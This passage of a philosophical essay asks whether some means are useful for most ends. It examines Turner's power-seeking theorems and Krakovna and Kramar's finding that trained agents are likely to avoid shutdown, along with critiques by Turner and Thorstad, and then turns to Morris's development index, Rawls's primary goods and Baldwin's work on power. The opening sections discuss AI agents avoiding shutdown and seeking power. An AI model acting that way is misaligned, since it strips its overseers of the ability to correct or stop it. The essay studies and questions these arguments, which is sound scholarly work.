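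The simplest case is a Pac-Man who can end up at the ghost, a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and the ghost gets the 10 in two of them. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives the other four, in which Pac-Man survives. The result also covers an agent that picks an outcome at random, and a learner that tries out actions and keeps the one that gave the highest reward. It does not cover an agent that goes to the ghost whatever its setting.

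Turner and Tadepalli's results help predict what imperfect agents will do, but because they also cover agents that choose badly, they are weaker evidence about which means are better. Frequent choice of an option is evidence that it is useful only if agents choose well. In the case of one outcome on the left and three on the right, an agent that picks a final state at random goes right three times in four. So does an agent that always picks the outcome it likes least, because the smallest of the four rewards is on the right in 18 of the 24 orders. That agent would do better, by its own preferences, if it had only the outcome on the left.

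In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent has learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training, and then has to choose in a new situation whether to let itself be shut down. Under further simplifying assumptions, they show that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. They consider only the reward functions that training leaves open, which is a more realistic way to predict behaviour but does not cover every possible end.

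### Chance, loops and ways back

The copy condition is strict, and small changes to the environment can break it. Chance is the most common difficulty, since no real machine is perfectly reliable. Suppose the single press always makes A, while the flexible press can be set to make B or C, but one part in ten comes out as the other kind. The prices of the three products are 1, 0.95 and 0, in some order. Without errors, the flexible press would be the better buy in four of the six orders. With them, it earns an average of only 0.9 per part when A is worth 0.95, so the single press wins in those two orders as well as in the two where A is worth 1. The flexible press is now better in only two of the six orders, although it still gives its owner a choice between two products and the single press gives no choice.

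The average is more robust than the vote here. If the three prices are independent and uniform, the flexible press earns about 0.63 on average despite its slips, and the single press earns 0.5. Turner and colleagues say that their theorems apply to environments with chance, which is true when the probabilities on the two sides match. They acknowledge that irregular probabilities make this condition hard to meet and leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

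Loops complicate the comparison because they can contain more states than the agent has options. Suppose that left leads to one final state, while right leads to three states that the agent must keep cycling through. A patient agent that goes right gets the average of the three rewards and has no further choice. If one of the four states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, right is better in three of the four possible arrangements. If three states have a reward of 1 and the fourth has 0, left is better in three of the four. So neither direction is better in most arrangements for every set of rewards.

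A choice matters less when the agent can reverse it. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient owner who could exchange one press for the other at any time, free of charge, would hardly care which she had first. The theorems are most informative about choices that an agent cannot undo, such as those that lead to its destruction.

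The agent's skill matters as well. POWER assumes an optimal policy for every reward function, even one the agent has no way of knowing, such as the policy that picks the winning lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues compare an environment with two easily reached final states to one with three, two of which can be reached only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. A perfect agent has more POWER in the environment with three. A real learner would never find the two hidden states, so it does better in the other environment, where it has two usable options instead of one. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows. An engineer comparing two tools would need that version, because a machine with a hundred functions is no better than a simple one for someone who can work only one of them.

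### Turner's reservations and Thorstad's objections

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from the theorems. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He and his colleagues were more careful in the original paper, where they wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

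In May 2023, a year after the thesis, Turner added a warning to his online explanation of the theory. He still considered the explanation "correct in its narrow technical claims" but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. His reason was that it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. Turner and Tadepalli had already noted that a reward signal changes the network during training, but this does not ensure that the finished system will try to maximise reward. If it does not, counting reward functions is a poor way to learn which goals trained systems will have.

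Thorstad's criticism is broader. People worry that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture about the accumulation of resources. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that theorists assume machines clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they should not. He also argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, and that some of the dangers they identify may have easy technical fixes. In his 2026 paper, he drops some of these points and develops three challenges to Turner's theorems in more detail. He concludes that neither the informal arguments he considers nor the theorems establish catastrophic power-seeking.

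Most of this concerns Goal Pursuit, whether agents would pursue certain means, while a claim of technical superiority requires only Goal Realization, that the means would be useful to them. Thorstad's answer to Benson-Tilsen and Soares relies on energy being useful. He points out that if designers give the region where humans live a large enough weight, the agent will move resources into it from elsewhere. The weights determine where the resources go, but an agent that cares about any region would rather have the energy to use.

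Two of his challenges apply more broadly, because they concern the counting itself. In the first, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. The agent can move between any two states inside, and each state stands for some harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of everything outside, and entering is optimal for most reward functions. In the case of one outcome on the left against three on the right, replacing the left outcome with nine such states makes left optimal with probability 9/12.

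Thorstad argues that if defenders of the theorems accept the result, people can make machines harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If the defenders reply that a sensible agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same, they give up the counting method they used to show that shutdown is unattractive. This reply seems right, but it undermines the ranking of means as well as the prediction, because what is better for "most" ends then depends on which outcomes differ in a way that matters. For example, listing part A in nine colours does not improve the single press.

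Thorstad's other challenge is that facts about swapped ends don't establish what anyone's actual ends are. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. As before, there is one outcome against three, so a crime comes out best in 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values. His upbringing and capacity to learn made the other assignments very unlikely, so nobody would conclude that he is likely to commit a crime or that he was lucky to end up with his values. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some swapped versions may be likelier in practice than others.

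The part of the theory that stands is a conditional claim. If the outcomes are distinct and nothing suggests which side contains the best one, the side with more outcomes is more likely to contain it. This claim requires no assumption about what agents will do, and neither Turner's doubts about training nor Thorstad's doubts about pursuit affect it. It gives the workshop owner a good reason to buy the flexible press when she knows nothing about prices. But if nine out of ten workshops in her county have standing orders for part A, the single press is better for most of their owners, even though the flexible press is better in 18 of the 24 possible orderings.

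## Combining all-purpose goods in one index

Turner's theorems start from a list of possible outcomes, and nobody could write one for a real country. It is easier to measure the all-purpose goods themselves. If energy, weapons, money and knowledge help with most ends, we could score a society or a person on each of them, add up the scores, and rank any two by their totals. Anthropologists and historians have tried this with whole societies, and philosophers have tried it with people's positions within one society. Both groups had to decide how much each good is worth relative to the others.

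### White's energy and Morris's four traits

The American anthropologist Leslie White used a single good, energy. Currie (2014) explains in *Developing Scales of Development* that White defined the evolution of human societies by their growing ability to harness and use energy. Energy per person is a convenient scale because it has a physical unit and a single good needs no weighting. Energy is also a strong candidate for an all-purpose good, since people need it for ends as different as heating a hospital, casting a church bell and firing a cannon.

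In 2008 the average American used 43 times as much energy as the average Bangladeshi. Pomeranz (2011), in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, writes that nobody could seriously doubt that this reflects a real difference in what the two countries can do. But Canadians used twice as much per person as the Japanese, and North Koreans almost twice as much as Filipinos. Pomeranz attributes such gaps to climate, culture, the mix of industries and the efficiency of machines. He points out that beef stew followed by ice cream takes far more energy than stir-fried chicken followed by berries, without necessarily being better. A society could therefore rise on this scale by wasting fuel. To correct for waste, we would have to separate useful from useless energy, which is the valuation that Heyne said engineers always make.

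Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, combined energy with three other goods. He wanted to explain why a few countries around the North Atlantic came to dominate the world, and he thought historians disagreed partly because they had never agreed on what they were trying to explain. *Social Development* (Morris 2010) defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment "to get things done". His longer definition covers feeding, clothing and housing people, explaining the world, settling disputes, and gaining power over other communities or resisting theirs.

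He modelled his index on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Like its designers, he looked for the smallest set of measurable traits that would cover his definition. He chose energy capture per person, organisation (measured by the size of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. One requirement was that each trait be independent of culture, so he left out the quality of art and literature, which cultures judge by different standards.

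A society can score up to 250 points for each trait, or 1,000 in all, and the highest level in 2000 scores the full 250. In *The Measure of Civilization*, a talk about the index, Morris (2013) explained the method with city populations. Tokyo had 26.7 million people in 2000 and scored 250, so one point equals 106,800 people. New York, with 16.7 million, scored 156, and London in 1900, with 6.6 million, scored 62. Americans captured the most energy in 2000, about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, so one point for energy equals 920 kilocalories. War-making has no natural unit, so Morris estimated the scores of earlier armies by comparing their size, weapons and effectiveness with those of the strongest army in 2000.

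He then compared East and West since about 14,000 BCE. By "the West" he meant the societies that descend from the first farmers of south-west Asia, including ancient Egypt and Iraq. "The East" meant those that descend from the first farmers of the Yellow and Yangzi river valleys. In each century he scored only the most developed part of each region. The West led about 90 per cent of the time. The East led from roughly 550 CE until 1771, when both stood at 43 points. Neither region rose far above that level until it began to burn fossil fuels on a large scale, and by 2000 the West had 906 points.

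### Which things a society can get done

Morris holds that his index requires no judgement about what is good. In *The Measure of Civilization*, the book that the talk introduced, Morris (2013) calls social development "a value-neutral analytical category". He gives modern Japan a higher score than medieval Japan because it has computerised factories, aircraft and high-tech health care. He adds that this implies nothing about whether the modern Japanese are worthier or happier than their ancestors, or about what harm their development has done.

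One can measure a society's abilities without judging it morally, but the measure may still depend on ends, because people want to get different things done. A society that is good at conquering its neighbours may be bad at keeping its own children alive. To say which of two societies is more able, we need to know which tasks count and how much.

Pomeranz makes this criticism with historical cases. Early empires could usually defeat stateless peoples in war but did not necessarily give their own subjects a better material life. The Prussian army of Frederick II would surely have destroyed any Roman legion, yet it isn't clear that Prussians were more prosperous than Romans. Steppe nomads fought Song China more successfully than one would expect given China's far greater wealth and better administration. Hunter-gatherers, who score very low on the index, can reshape whole landscapes by burning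 them. Pomeranz also distinguishes affecting the environment from controlling it, since control has to last for some time and requires more than the power to destroy.

He concludes that Morris has measured power, especially military power, and should have called it that. He objects to the word "development" because people may regard the destruction of a less "developed" society as inevitable or even good, and are less likely to do so if they call the society merely less powerful. He also thinks power is easier to measure without reference to culture than development is, because wars have winners and losers. If the index is understood to measure power, he accepts a rough one as better than none and thinks the four traits are a reasonable place to start.

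In the 2013 book, Morris declines to change the name to "social power", mainly because the sociologist Michael Mann already uses that term for something else. This is a fair point about the label, but it does not meet the objection that an ability to do one thing may not carry over to another. Morris gives a better reply elsewhere, which is that anyone who thinks he measured the wrong thing should find something that does more to explain why the West rules. He also accepts that no single index could answer every question, and he recommends designing several, each for a particular problem. This is a good defence of his index as a historian's tool, but it makes the choice of traits depend on a purpose. Someone who asked which societies gave their members the longest lives would choose different traits and might rank the same societies differently.

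### How equal weights came to favour energy

In the talk, Morris said that he had no particular reason to give one trait more weight than another, so he weighted them equally, "which may be wrong". But Pomeranz found from Morris's figures that, in practice, energy accounts for 75 to 90 per cent of the total at most dates before the Industrial Revolution.

The imbalance comes from measuring every trait against the year 2000. Pre-industrial armies were so weak compared with nuclear weapons, and handwriting and printing so slow compared with the internet, that in 1770 neither East nor West scored a full point for war-making or information technology. Energy per person has grown much less since then, so earlier societies still score substantially on it. Around 1800 the West led in energy by only 6 per cent, but this lead was worth a little over two points, more than four times what the West gained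 for all its military progress from 3000 BCE, before chariots and iron weapons, to the age of Napoleon. Pomeranz concludes that for almost all of history the index in effect measures how much fuel a society burned. He recommends separate indices for shorter periods.

The weights depend on the reference year. By Morris's estimates, energy per person doubled during the twentieth century, while the largest city quadrupled in size, war-making capacity grew fifty-fold and information technology eighty-fold. If he had awarded the full 250 points for the levels of 1900, every earlier society's score on each trait would have been multiplied by that trait's growth over the century. The traits would still have had equal nominal weights, and the designer of an index of AI capability can run into the same problem.

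Morris answers that the choice of traits makes little difference, because they rose and fell together for most of history. The evidence supports him on the broad pattern. If he counts only energy, the West still leads for about 90 per cent of the time, and the East leads from roughly 550 to 1750. Currie finds a similar pattern in the sizes of the largest cities alone, where the West leads early and China leads from about 600 to 1800. Morris gets much the same result if he takes the logarithm of each score before adding them, which reduces the share that comes from energy.

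His test for errors is less convincing. Raising all Western scores by 10 per cent and lowering all Eastern ones by 10 per cent, or the reverse, leaves the main pattern in place. Changes of 20 per cent alter it, but Morris rejects them because they produce results he considers impossible, such as China being ahead of the West during the Opium War of 1840–42, when the British fleet defeated the Chinese one. His argument rules out large errors only if we already agree that the winner of a naval war must be more developed. The test also changes a region's scores on all four traits together, so it cannot show what would happen if one trait counted for more. Currie adds that Morris set some war-making scores by comparing Eastern armies directly with Western ones, which builds part of the answer into the index.

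### Goods that people want whatever else they want

The American philosopher John Rawls needed a scale to compare how well off people are under different social institutions. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asked what principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their class, their talents or even what they want from life. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, suggests that Rawls hid people's ends because those who shared a popular way of life could otherwise use their numbers to push through principles that suited it.

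But people who know nothing about their ends have no basis for choosing anything. Rawls therefore lets them know that they want *primary goods*, which a rational person is presumed to want whatever else they want. Some of these, such as health and intelligence, come from nature. Society distributes the others: basic rights and freedoms, opportunities, positions of authority, money and property, and the social conditions that support self-respect. The choosers assume that it is always rational to want more of these goods. One of Rawls's principles is that inequalities must benefit the people who are worst off, and he measures how well off people are by their share of primary goods.

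Kis points out that this assumes no one behind the veil will turn out to have an end that conflicts with having more primary goods and matters more to them. Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz both argued in 1973 that some people do have such ends, and that the list of primary goods favours individualists. Money and freedom of choice are more useful to someone with a private plan of life than to someone who believes that people can live well only in a close community with shared property and customs.

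People can refuse what they don't want, which partly answers this objection. A monk who inherits a fortune is no worse off, because he can give it away, just as an agent can ignore extra options. Kis himself imagines an ascetic who works very hard and gives away everything beyond bare subsistence. The ascetic doesn't want to keep wealth, but he would be glad to earn more because he could then give more away.

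Refusing a good does not help when it is a feature of the whole society. Kis describes a conservative who fears that too much public argument will destroy the traditions he lives by. He can keep quiet, but he can't escape the effects of everyone else's free speech. Similarly, a villager who relies on exchanging gifts and favours with neighbours may lose this way of life when they start selling their surplus, even if she never goes to market. Each neighbour may expect to be the only one who sells and to still get help in a bad year. When all of them sell, no one has a surplus left to give, and the old system collapses although nobody chose to end it.

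Kis considers several defences of the list. Allen Buchanan argued that a rational person knows her ends may change, so she wants freedom and wealth that she could use for new ones. Kis replies that an ascetic who saved money in case he later became a hedonist would betray his present convictions. Will Kymlicka argued that communal ways of life are free to attract members, and that if too few people join, it is because they have not been persuaded. Kis answers that the only commune people in a market society can join is one surrounded by markets, which may be much less attractive than a fully communal society.

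Kis argues that we can't tell whether the worst-off communalist in an individualist society would suffer more than the worst-off individualist in a communal one without first deciding which of them is right about what a person's self-respect ought to rest on, since that is what their complaints concern.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*. People differ in what they can do with the same goods. A woman who uses a wheelchair and earns 35,000 a year may have to spend 10,000 on equipment and help, which leaves her less for everything else than a neighbour who earns 30,000 and has no such costs. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities instead, meaning what they are able to do and be. *John Rawls' Primary Goods Approach to Justice* treats this as the main alternative to Rawls. More income is still useful to the woman, so Sen's objection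 does not affect the claim that a good is useful to any given person. It does mean that we cannot tell which of two people is better placed just by comparing what they own. There are also many kinds of capability, such as moving about, eating well and taking part in public life, so combining them in a single measure requires weights too.

Rawls later changed his argument for primary goods. The foreword to a reprint of the original edition of *A Theory of Justice* lists their nature and justification among the important issues on which criticism led him to revise the book. His later work bases the list of primary goods on a conception of persons with two "moral powers": a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. In this version, the choosers want primary goods because people need them to develop and exercise these powers.

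With this change, Rawls concedes that the goods are not useful for every end. They are useful to people who have an interest in being citizens of a certain kind, and someone who wants never to question an inherited faith has less reason to want them. Rawls made a similar change to his principle of liberty after criticism from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. He replaced the "most extensive" equal liberty with a "fully adequate" scheme of liberties, again meaning adequate for the two moral powers. The revised list still covers a very wide range of ends, because a Catholic, a Marxist and a stockbroker could all accept this picture of a citizen without agreeing about how to live.

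### Putting weights on the goods

Even if everyone wanted all the primary goods, Rawls would still have to combine them. In *The Indexing Problem*, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2022) says that the choosers should prefer one set of principles to another if it dominates the other, with dominance measured in primary goods instead of ends. But if one set would provide more opportunity and less wealth than the other, the choosers need an index, a single number for the worth of a whole bundle of goods.

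Rawls tried to keep the problem small. He gave basic liberties strict priority, so a society that has escaped starvation may not give up any liberty for any amount of income. Fair equality of opportunity comes next and has the same priority over what remains. He then needed an index only for the worst-off group, whose members he thought would usually lack both income and authority, so there would be little need to weigh one against the other. For the rest he relied on "our intuitive capacities". Wolff (2013) quotes that phrase in *THE INDEXING PROBLEM PART ONE* and calls the whole treatment arbitrary in the extreme.

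Kis finds two gaps in Rawls's proposal to concentrate on the worst-off group. First, identifying that group already requires comparisons across society. For example, it is not obvious whether a badly paid official with some authority is worse off than a better-paid labourer with none. Second, Rawls's discussion leaves out self-respect, although he called it perhaps the most important primary good.

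Strict priority avoids choosing an exchange rate only by making one good count for infinitely more than another. A mathematical result explains why it is hard to do better without a common unit. Suppose we know only how at least three societies rank on each good, and we want a rule that turns any such rankings into a single complete and consistent one. The rule should put one society above another if it is ahead on every good, and it should compare any two societies using only how those two rank on each good. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any such rule must rank societies by a single good, so that a society with more of that good ranks higher even if it has less of everything else. The usual solutions are to say how much a unit of one good is worth in units of another, or to leave some pairs unranked.

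Setting an exchange rate between the goods is easy, but the result may depend on the rate chosen. Suppose society X scores 200 on energy and 50 on war-making, Y scores 120 on both, and Z scores 60 on energy and 100 on war-making.

| Society | Energy | War-making | Equal weights | War-making counts double | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 50 | 250 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Y | 120 | 120 | 240 | 360 | 14,400 |
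| Z | 60 | 100 | 160 | 260 | 6,000 |

X leads Y with equal weights and trails it if war-making counts double. The order changes once a point for war-making is worth more than 8/7 of a point for energy, a difference of about 14 per cent. People who fear invasion have reason to give war-making more weight than that, and people who live on a remote island have reason to give it less, so the two groups can rank X and Y differently without misunderstanding the scores.

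Even with equal weights, the order depends on how we combine the scores. If we multiply them instead of adding them, Y ranks above X. Adding the logarithms of the scores gives the same order as multiplying them, so the correction that Morris tried on his own index would reverse the result here. Multiplication favours societies with balanced scores, which makes sense if energy is of little use to people who can't defend it, but this is also a view about what the goods are for.

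Economists and philosophers have studied Rawls's version of the problem using social choice theory, the field that grew out of Arrow's theorem. Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, observes that the index gives Rawls's rule about the worst off its content, and that Rawls doesn't adequately explain how to construct it. *Rawls's Theory of Justice* (Plott, 1978) is subtitled "An Impossibility Result". Blair (1988) took up the subject again in *The primary-goods indexation problem in Rawls's theory of justice*.

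An index can go wrong when people have different ends. Suppose Ann cares three times as much about income as about authority, and Bob cares three times as much about authority as about income. Under one arrangement, Ann has 8 units of income and 1 of authority, while Bob has 1 of income and 8 of authority. Under another, each has 5 of both. An index that adds the two goods gives each person 9 under the first arrangement and 10 under the second. But by their own weights, each gets 25 from the first and only 20 from the second, so both would consider themselves worse off under the arrangement with the higher index. No fixed pair of weights could match both Ann's priorities and Bob's.

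### Rankings that hold for all reasonable weights

Gibbard responded with a version of Rawls's rule that uses no index, only a partial ranking of people's prospects for opportunities. Sen defended a similar approach to capabilities, which he called the intersection approach. We consider every set of weights that someone could reasonably hold and keep only the rankings that hold under all of them.

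Comparing rankings across a range of weights is the best reply to the objection that an index needs a choice of ends, because some comparisons don't depend on that choice. Y is ahead of Z on both energy and war-making, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. X also ranks above Z as long as a point for war-making is worth less than 2.8 points for energy. If everyone agrees that war-making deserves between half and twice the weight of energy, they can rank X above Z without settling the exact figure, even though Z has a stronger army than X. That range doesn't settle whether X or Y ranks higher.

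How many pairs of societies we can rank therefore depends on which weights we count as reasonable. If we allow every positive weight, we can only rank Y above Z. If we allow only one set of weights, we can rank all three societies, but the order depends on our choice of weights. A range in between gives an intermediate result, and anyone who narrows it has to explain why the excluded weights are unreasonable. Some people may even want to give war-making a negative weight, because they think a government with a strong army is more likely to go to war. For them, Y's lead over Z on both goods would not be enough to make Y better.

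Some of Morris's comparisons depend on the weights much more than others. Modern Japan is ahead of medieval Japan on all four traits, so no choice of positive weights could reverse the order. Around 1800, however, the West was ahead by 6 per cent on energy, while China still had the largest cities. Morris's date for the West overtaking the East, 1771, therefore depends on how many people in a capital city he counts as equal to a kilocalorie of energy.

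## The view that nothing is a resource apart from its use

Weighing energy against armies assumes that both are resources and that a country has a definite amount of each. The American economist Frank Knight doubted this in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). The political scientist David Baldwin quotes him in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) as saying that a thing is a resource "solely because of the uses to which it can be put". Knight added that the amount of a resource depends even more plainly on its use. Suppose one wood contains a few hundred tall, straight pines, and another contains twice the weight of crooked oak. A shipwright looking for masts would be right to call the first wood the larger resource, and a charcoal burner would be right to choose the second.

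Knight's remark is correct but, like Heyne's objection, it does not rule out dominance. Twice as many of the same pines are at least as good for masts, for charcoal and for anything else the owner may want, provided he can leave the surplus standing. The remark makes it hard to compare pine with oak, but we can still compare more pine with less. Baldwin made a stronger case by arguing that even having more of the same thing can leave its owner worse off.

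### Who is to do what

Baldwin wrote about power between states, which some theorists measured by adding up people, factories and weapons. He treated power as a kind of causation, in which A has power over B if A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. Anyone who makes a claim about power must therefore say or imply whom A influences and in what respect. A smile may get a manager's attention, while getting a raise may take a threat to resign. An architect can better judge whether he has enough materials once he knows whether he is building a birdhouse or a cathedral.

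The answer also depends on what B wants. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, points out that threatening a suicidal person with a gun gives no power over him. He also discusses a well-known example from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz of a sentry who levels his gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder is a soldier who always obeys sentries, the gun makes no difference. If he would rather die than turn back, the threat fails. If he came to be shot, he is using the sentry for his own purpose.

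A threat works only through the preferences of the person who receives it. To be useful for every end, it would have to work whatever the person making it and the recipient want, but some possible recipient would welcome it. Direct force depends less on the recipient's preferences. A sentry can keep even a fearless intruder out of a base by shooting him, though this can't make him reveal who sent him. Energy doesn't depend on preferences, since a litre of fuel lifts the same load whatever anyone wants. Power over people is therefore a weaker candidate for an all-purpose means than power over things.

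### A bridge hand in a poker game

States with far greater resources often fail to get their way against weaker ones. The United States, for example, failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam against an opponent with a much smaller economy and no nuclear weapons. Baldwin called this the "paradox of unrealized power" and considered two explanations. One is that the strong state used its resources badly because its leaders lacked skill or will. He preferred the other, that its resources were suited to a different task, so that it "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". When North Korea captured the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, in 1968, planes loaded with nuclear weapons were little use for rescuing it at short notice, though such planes may help to deter a nuclear attack.

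Baldwin objected that the first explanation makes any estimate of power impossible to refute. An analyst who counted two-headed goats, smog and the jawbones of asses as resources could explain a country's defeat in a third world war by blaming its leaders. Guzzini agrees that the problem with such analysis is less that it is wrong than "that it cannot go wrong".

Baldwin's own explanation can have the same problem. If every resource that fails is then said never to have been a resource in that setting, resources can't fail, by definition. The poker explanation explains something only if somebody says beforehand which game is being played and what the hand is worth in it. Baldwin wanted analysts to include a state's likely skill and commitment in their estimates from the start. But the more detail they include, the fewer cases each estimate covers. Guzzini concludes that Baldwin keeps power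 as a cause of events but gives up most of its value for prediction. An analyst who treats each situation separately may also be unable to say who is powerful overall.

Baldwin had a partial answer to this, because he let analysts define the setting as broadly or narrowly as suited their purpose. They could ignore remote possibilities, such as a war between Canada and the United States, and concentrate on those likely to matter. His argument does not rule out a very broad setting that covers many aims and many opponents, and whether one resource is better than another across that whole setting is a question of fact.

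### When an asset becomes a liability

Baldwin argued that a resource can be harmful, rather than merely useless, outside its proper setting, so having more of it can be worse than having less. Threatening voters with nuclear attack, he wrote, is a sure way to lose a mayoral election in New Haven. Possessing nuclear weapons also makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. A country that has prepared for a seven-year famine is less able to refuse when poorer countries ask for food. Baldwin also took from Schelling the argument that weapons suited to striking first can weaken deterrence. If such missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, an enemy who fears them has a reason to attack before their owner can launch them.

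The New Haven case proves less than the other three because the candidate loses by using the weapon, which he could have left alone. In the others, the owner suffers just for having the asset, because other people know about it and react, as with the shopkeeper's safe. These three are real exceptions to the rule that having more is never worse, though a secret store of grain would feed the country without attracting any requests.

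Baldwin used the exceptions against military planners who say that a country ready for the worst is ready for anything less. That reasoning works for savings, because a fund large enough for a catastrophe will also pay a chemist's bill. But if preparing for a nuclear war makes a country worse at winning over the people of a distant one, its larger arsenal doesn't give it all the options a smaller country has.

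### Why money is more general than weapons

*Fungibility* is how easily the owner of a resource can turn it from one purpose to another. Baldwin thought that political resources generally had little fungibility, but he accepted that analysts could rank them by how likely they were to work in most situations, on most people and for most aims. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for making credible threats or promises to come near the top, and two-headed goats and hula hoops near the bottom.

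This amounts to saying that some means are better for most ends, which is a large concession from Baldwin, who insisted that every statement about power needs at least a hypothetical purpose. He wanted analysts to assume that each resource is specific to its situation until they have evidence that it is useful more widely, rather than treat it as general until someone finds an exception.

He also thought that no political resource is nearly as easy to exchange as money. The owner of an oil field can exchange it for a factory, but a country with a nuclear deterrent can't exchange that for leadership of the world's poorer countries. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the German sociologist Georg Simmel had explained why money is unusual. A hammer is suited to certain jobs, but money has no purpose of its own, so it can serve any purpose that involves buying something. Money also gives its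 owner a choice that goods don't, because someone with 100 in cash can have any of the things that cost 100.

Exchange can rank things that do different jobs. Suppose someone offers the workshop owner one of two presses as a gift. The first sells for 12,000 and the second for 9,000, and she can buy and sell at these prices with no other costs. Whatever she wants to make, she should take the first, because she could sell it, buy the second and have 3,000 left. The first press therefore dominates the second even if she has no use for it as a press.

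If she lost a fifth of the price when selling, she would still get 9,600, and the ranking would hold. If she lost 30 per cent, she would get only 8,400, and which press was better would again depend on what she wanted to make. If sellers lose a share *c* of the price, this argument ranks two goods for every owner only when one costs at least 1/(1 − *c*) times as much as the other. With a loss of 20 per cent, the more expensive good must cost at least a quarter more. Fungibility therefore affects how complete an ends-free ranking can be. The argument ranks any two tradable goods when selling costs nothing, and fewer pairs as the losses grow.

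The workshop owner only has to decide which gift leaves her better placed, whereas Heyne used prices to find the most efficient use of a mountain. Prices still reflect what other people want, but she can treat them as a fact about her surroundings, like the weather.

However, money serves its owner's ends, whatever they are, only as far as other people and their institutions allow. She needs a buyer for the first press, a seller of the second who wants money, and a legal system that makes people pay what they owe. Sellers usually want money because they expect other people to accept it in turn. In prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War, cigarettes served as money, and men who didn't smoke accepted them because the smokers would. A banknote is nearly worthless to a castaway, and in most countries no one may legally sell a vote or a kidney.

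The French political theorist Raymond Aron thought the main difference between economics and the study of international politics was that states have no equivalent of money. As Guzzini explains, Aron argued that economists can put competing aims on one scale because people use money both to state values and to exchange goods. A theorist who adds warships to trade surpluses has to assume an exchange rate that no actual trade has established.

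Fungibility also depends on the time available. Drezner (2019) argues in *Power* that a country can't quickly turn its wealth or ideas into armed force during a crisis, but has more ways to convert one kind of power into another over a longer period. A steelworks is little help against an invasion next week, but in ten years it could equip an army. One country may therefore rank above another for a war this month and below it for a war in the next decade, even if their aims are the same in both wars.

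### What force can buy

The political scientist Robert Art defended the wider usefulness of military power in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996). Baldwin answered in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art replied in *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). According to Guzzini, Art argued that even without a precise measure, it would be absurd to deny that leaders can sometimes roughly judge one another's capabilities.

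Guzzini replies that a rough ranking of this kind is a convention, which helps leaders bargain only as long as they share it, and any of them can challenge it. This is true, but money also rests on a convention, so being conventional can't be what makes force less fungible. Force is less fungible because people follow its convention less widely and less steadily. Shopkeepers across a country accept the same coin at the same value, while governments seldom exchange military protection for anything and must negotiate the terms each time they do.

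Force has some use outside war because a state can exchange protection for other things. A government that relies on foreign troops for its defence may change its economic policy to keep them there, though bombs can't lower another country's interest rates. But the protector needs a partner who fears invasion, and that partner can offer only what it has. The protector also can't use a trade concession from an ally to settle a border dispute with someone else, whereas a seller can spend cash anywhere. Force is therefore more fungible than a strictly military view suggests, but much less fungible than money.

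Some theorists have avoided the question by calling force the "ultimate" form of power, to which other forms must be compared. Baldwin answered that most states settle most of their disputes without using or threatening force. He also doubted that American threats of force in 1973 had worked better than the Arab oil embargo.

### What the outcomes of wars can show

Another way to answer Baldwin is to check whether the side with more resources wins more often than chance would predict. Countries go to war or threaten it over farmland, religion, fishing rights and much else, so if the side with more resources does win more often, those resources are probably useful for many different ends. Morris's war-making scores also compare armies, but they are estimates of strength and don't record who won.

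The way the index is built matters a great deal here. Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, proposed a formula in the 1970s that Baldwin criticised at length:

perceived power = (population and territory + economic capability + military capability) × (strategic purpose + will)

Cline gave the United States 35 points for power and the Soviet Union 67.5. For strategic purpose he gave them 0.3 and 0.8, because he assigned high values to countries with clear plans to expand their influence. If two countries had identical resources and each scored 0.5 for will, this difference in purpose alone would make one more than 60 per cent more powerful than the other, because their multipliers would be 1.3 and 0.8. The multiplier therefore favours fitness for expansion, which is only one end, although the formula appears to measure power in general.

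Political scientists more often use a measure that leaves purpose out, the capability ratio, which is one side's share of the two sides' combined capabilities. To measure a state's capabilities, they average its shares of the world's population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, soldiers and military spending. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which states use, threaten or display force against each other. They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, which predicted the outcomes about ten times better.

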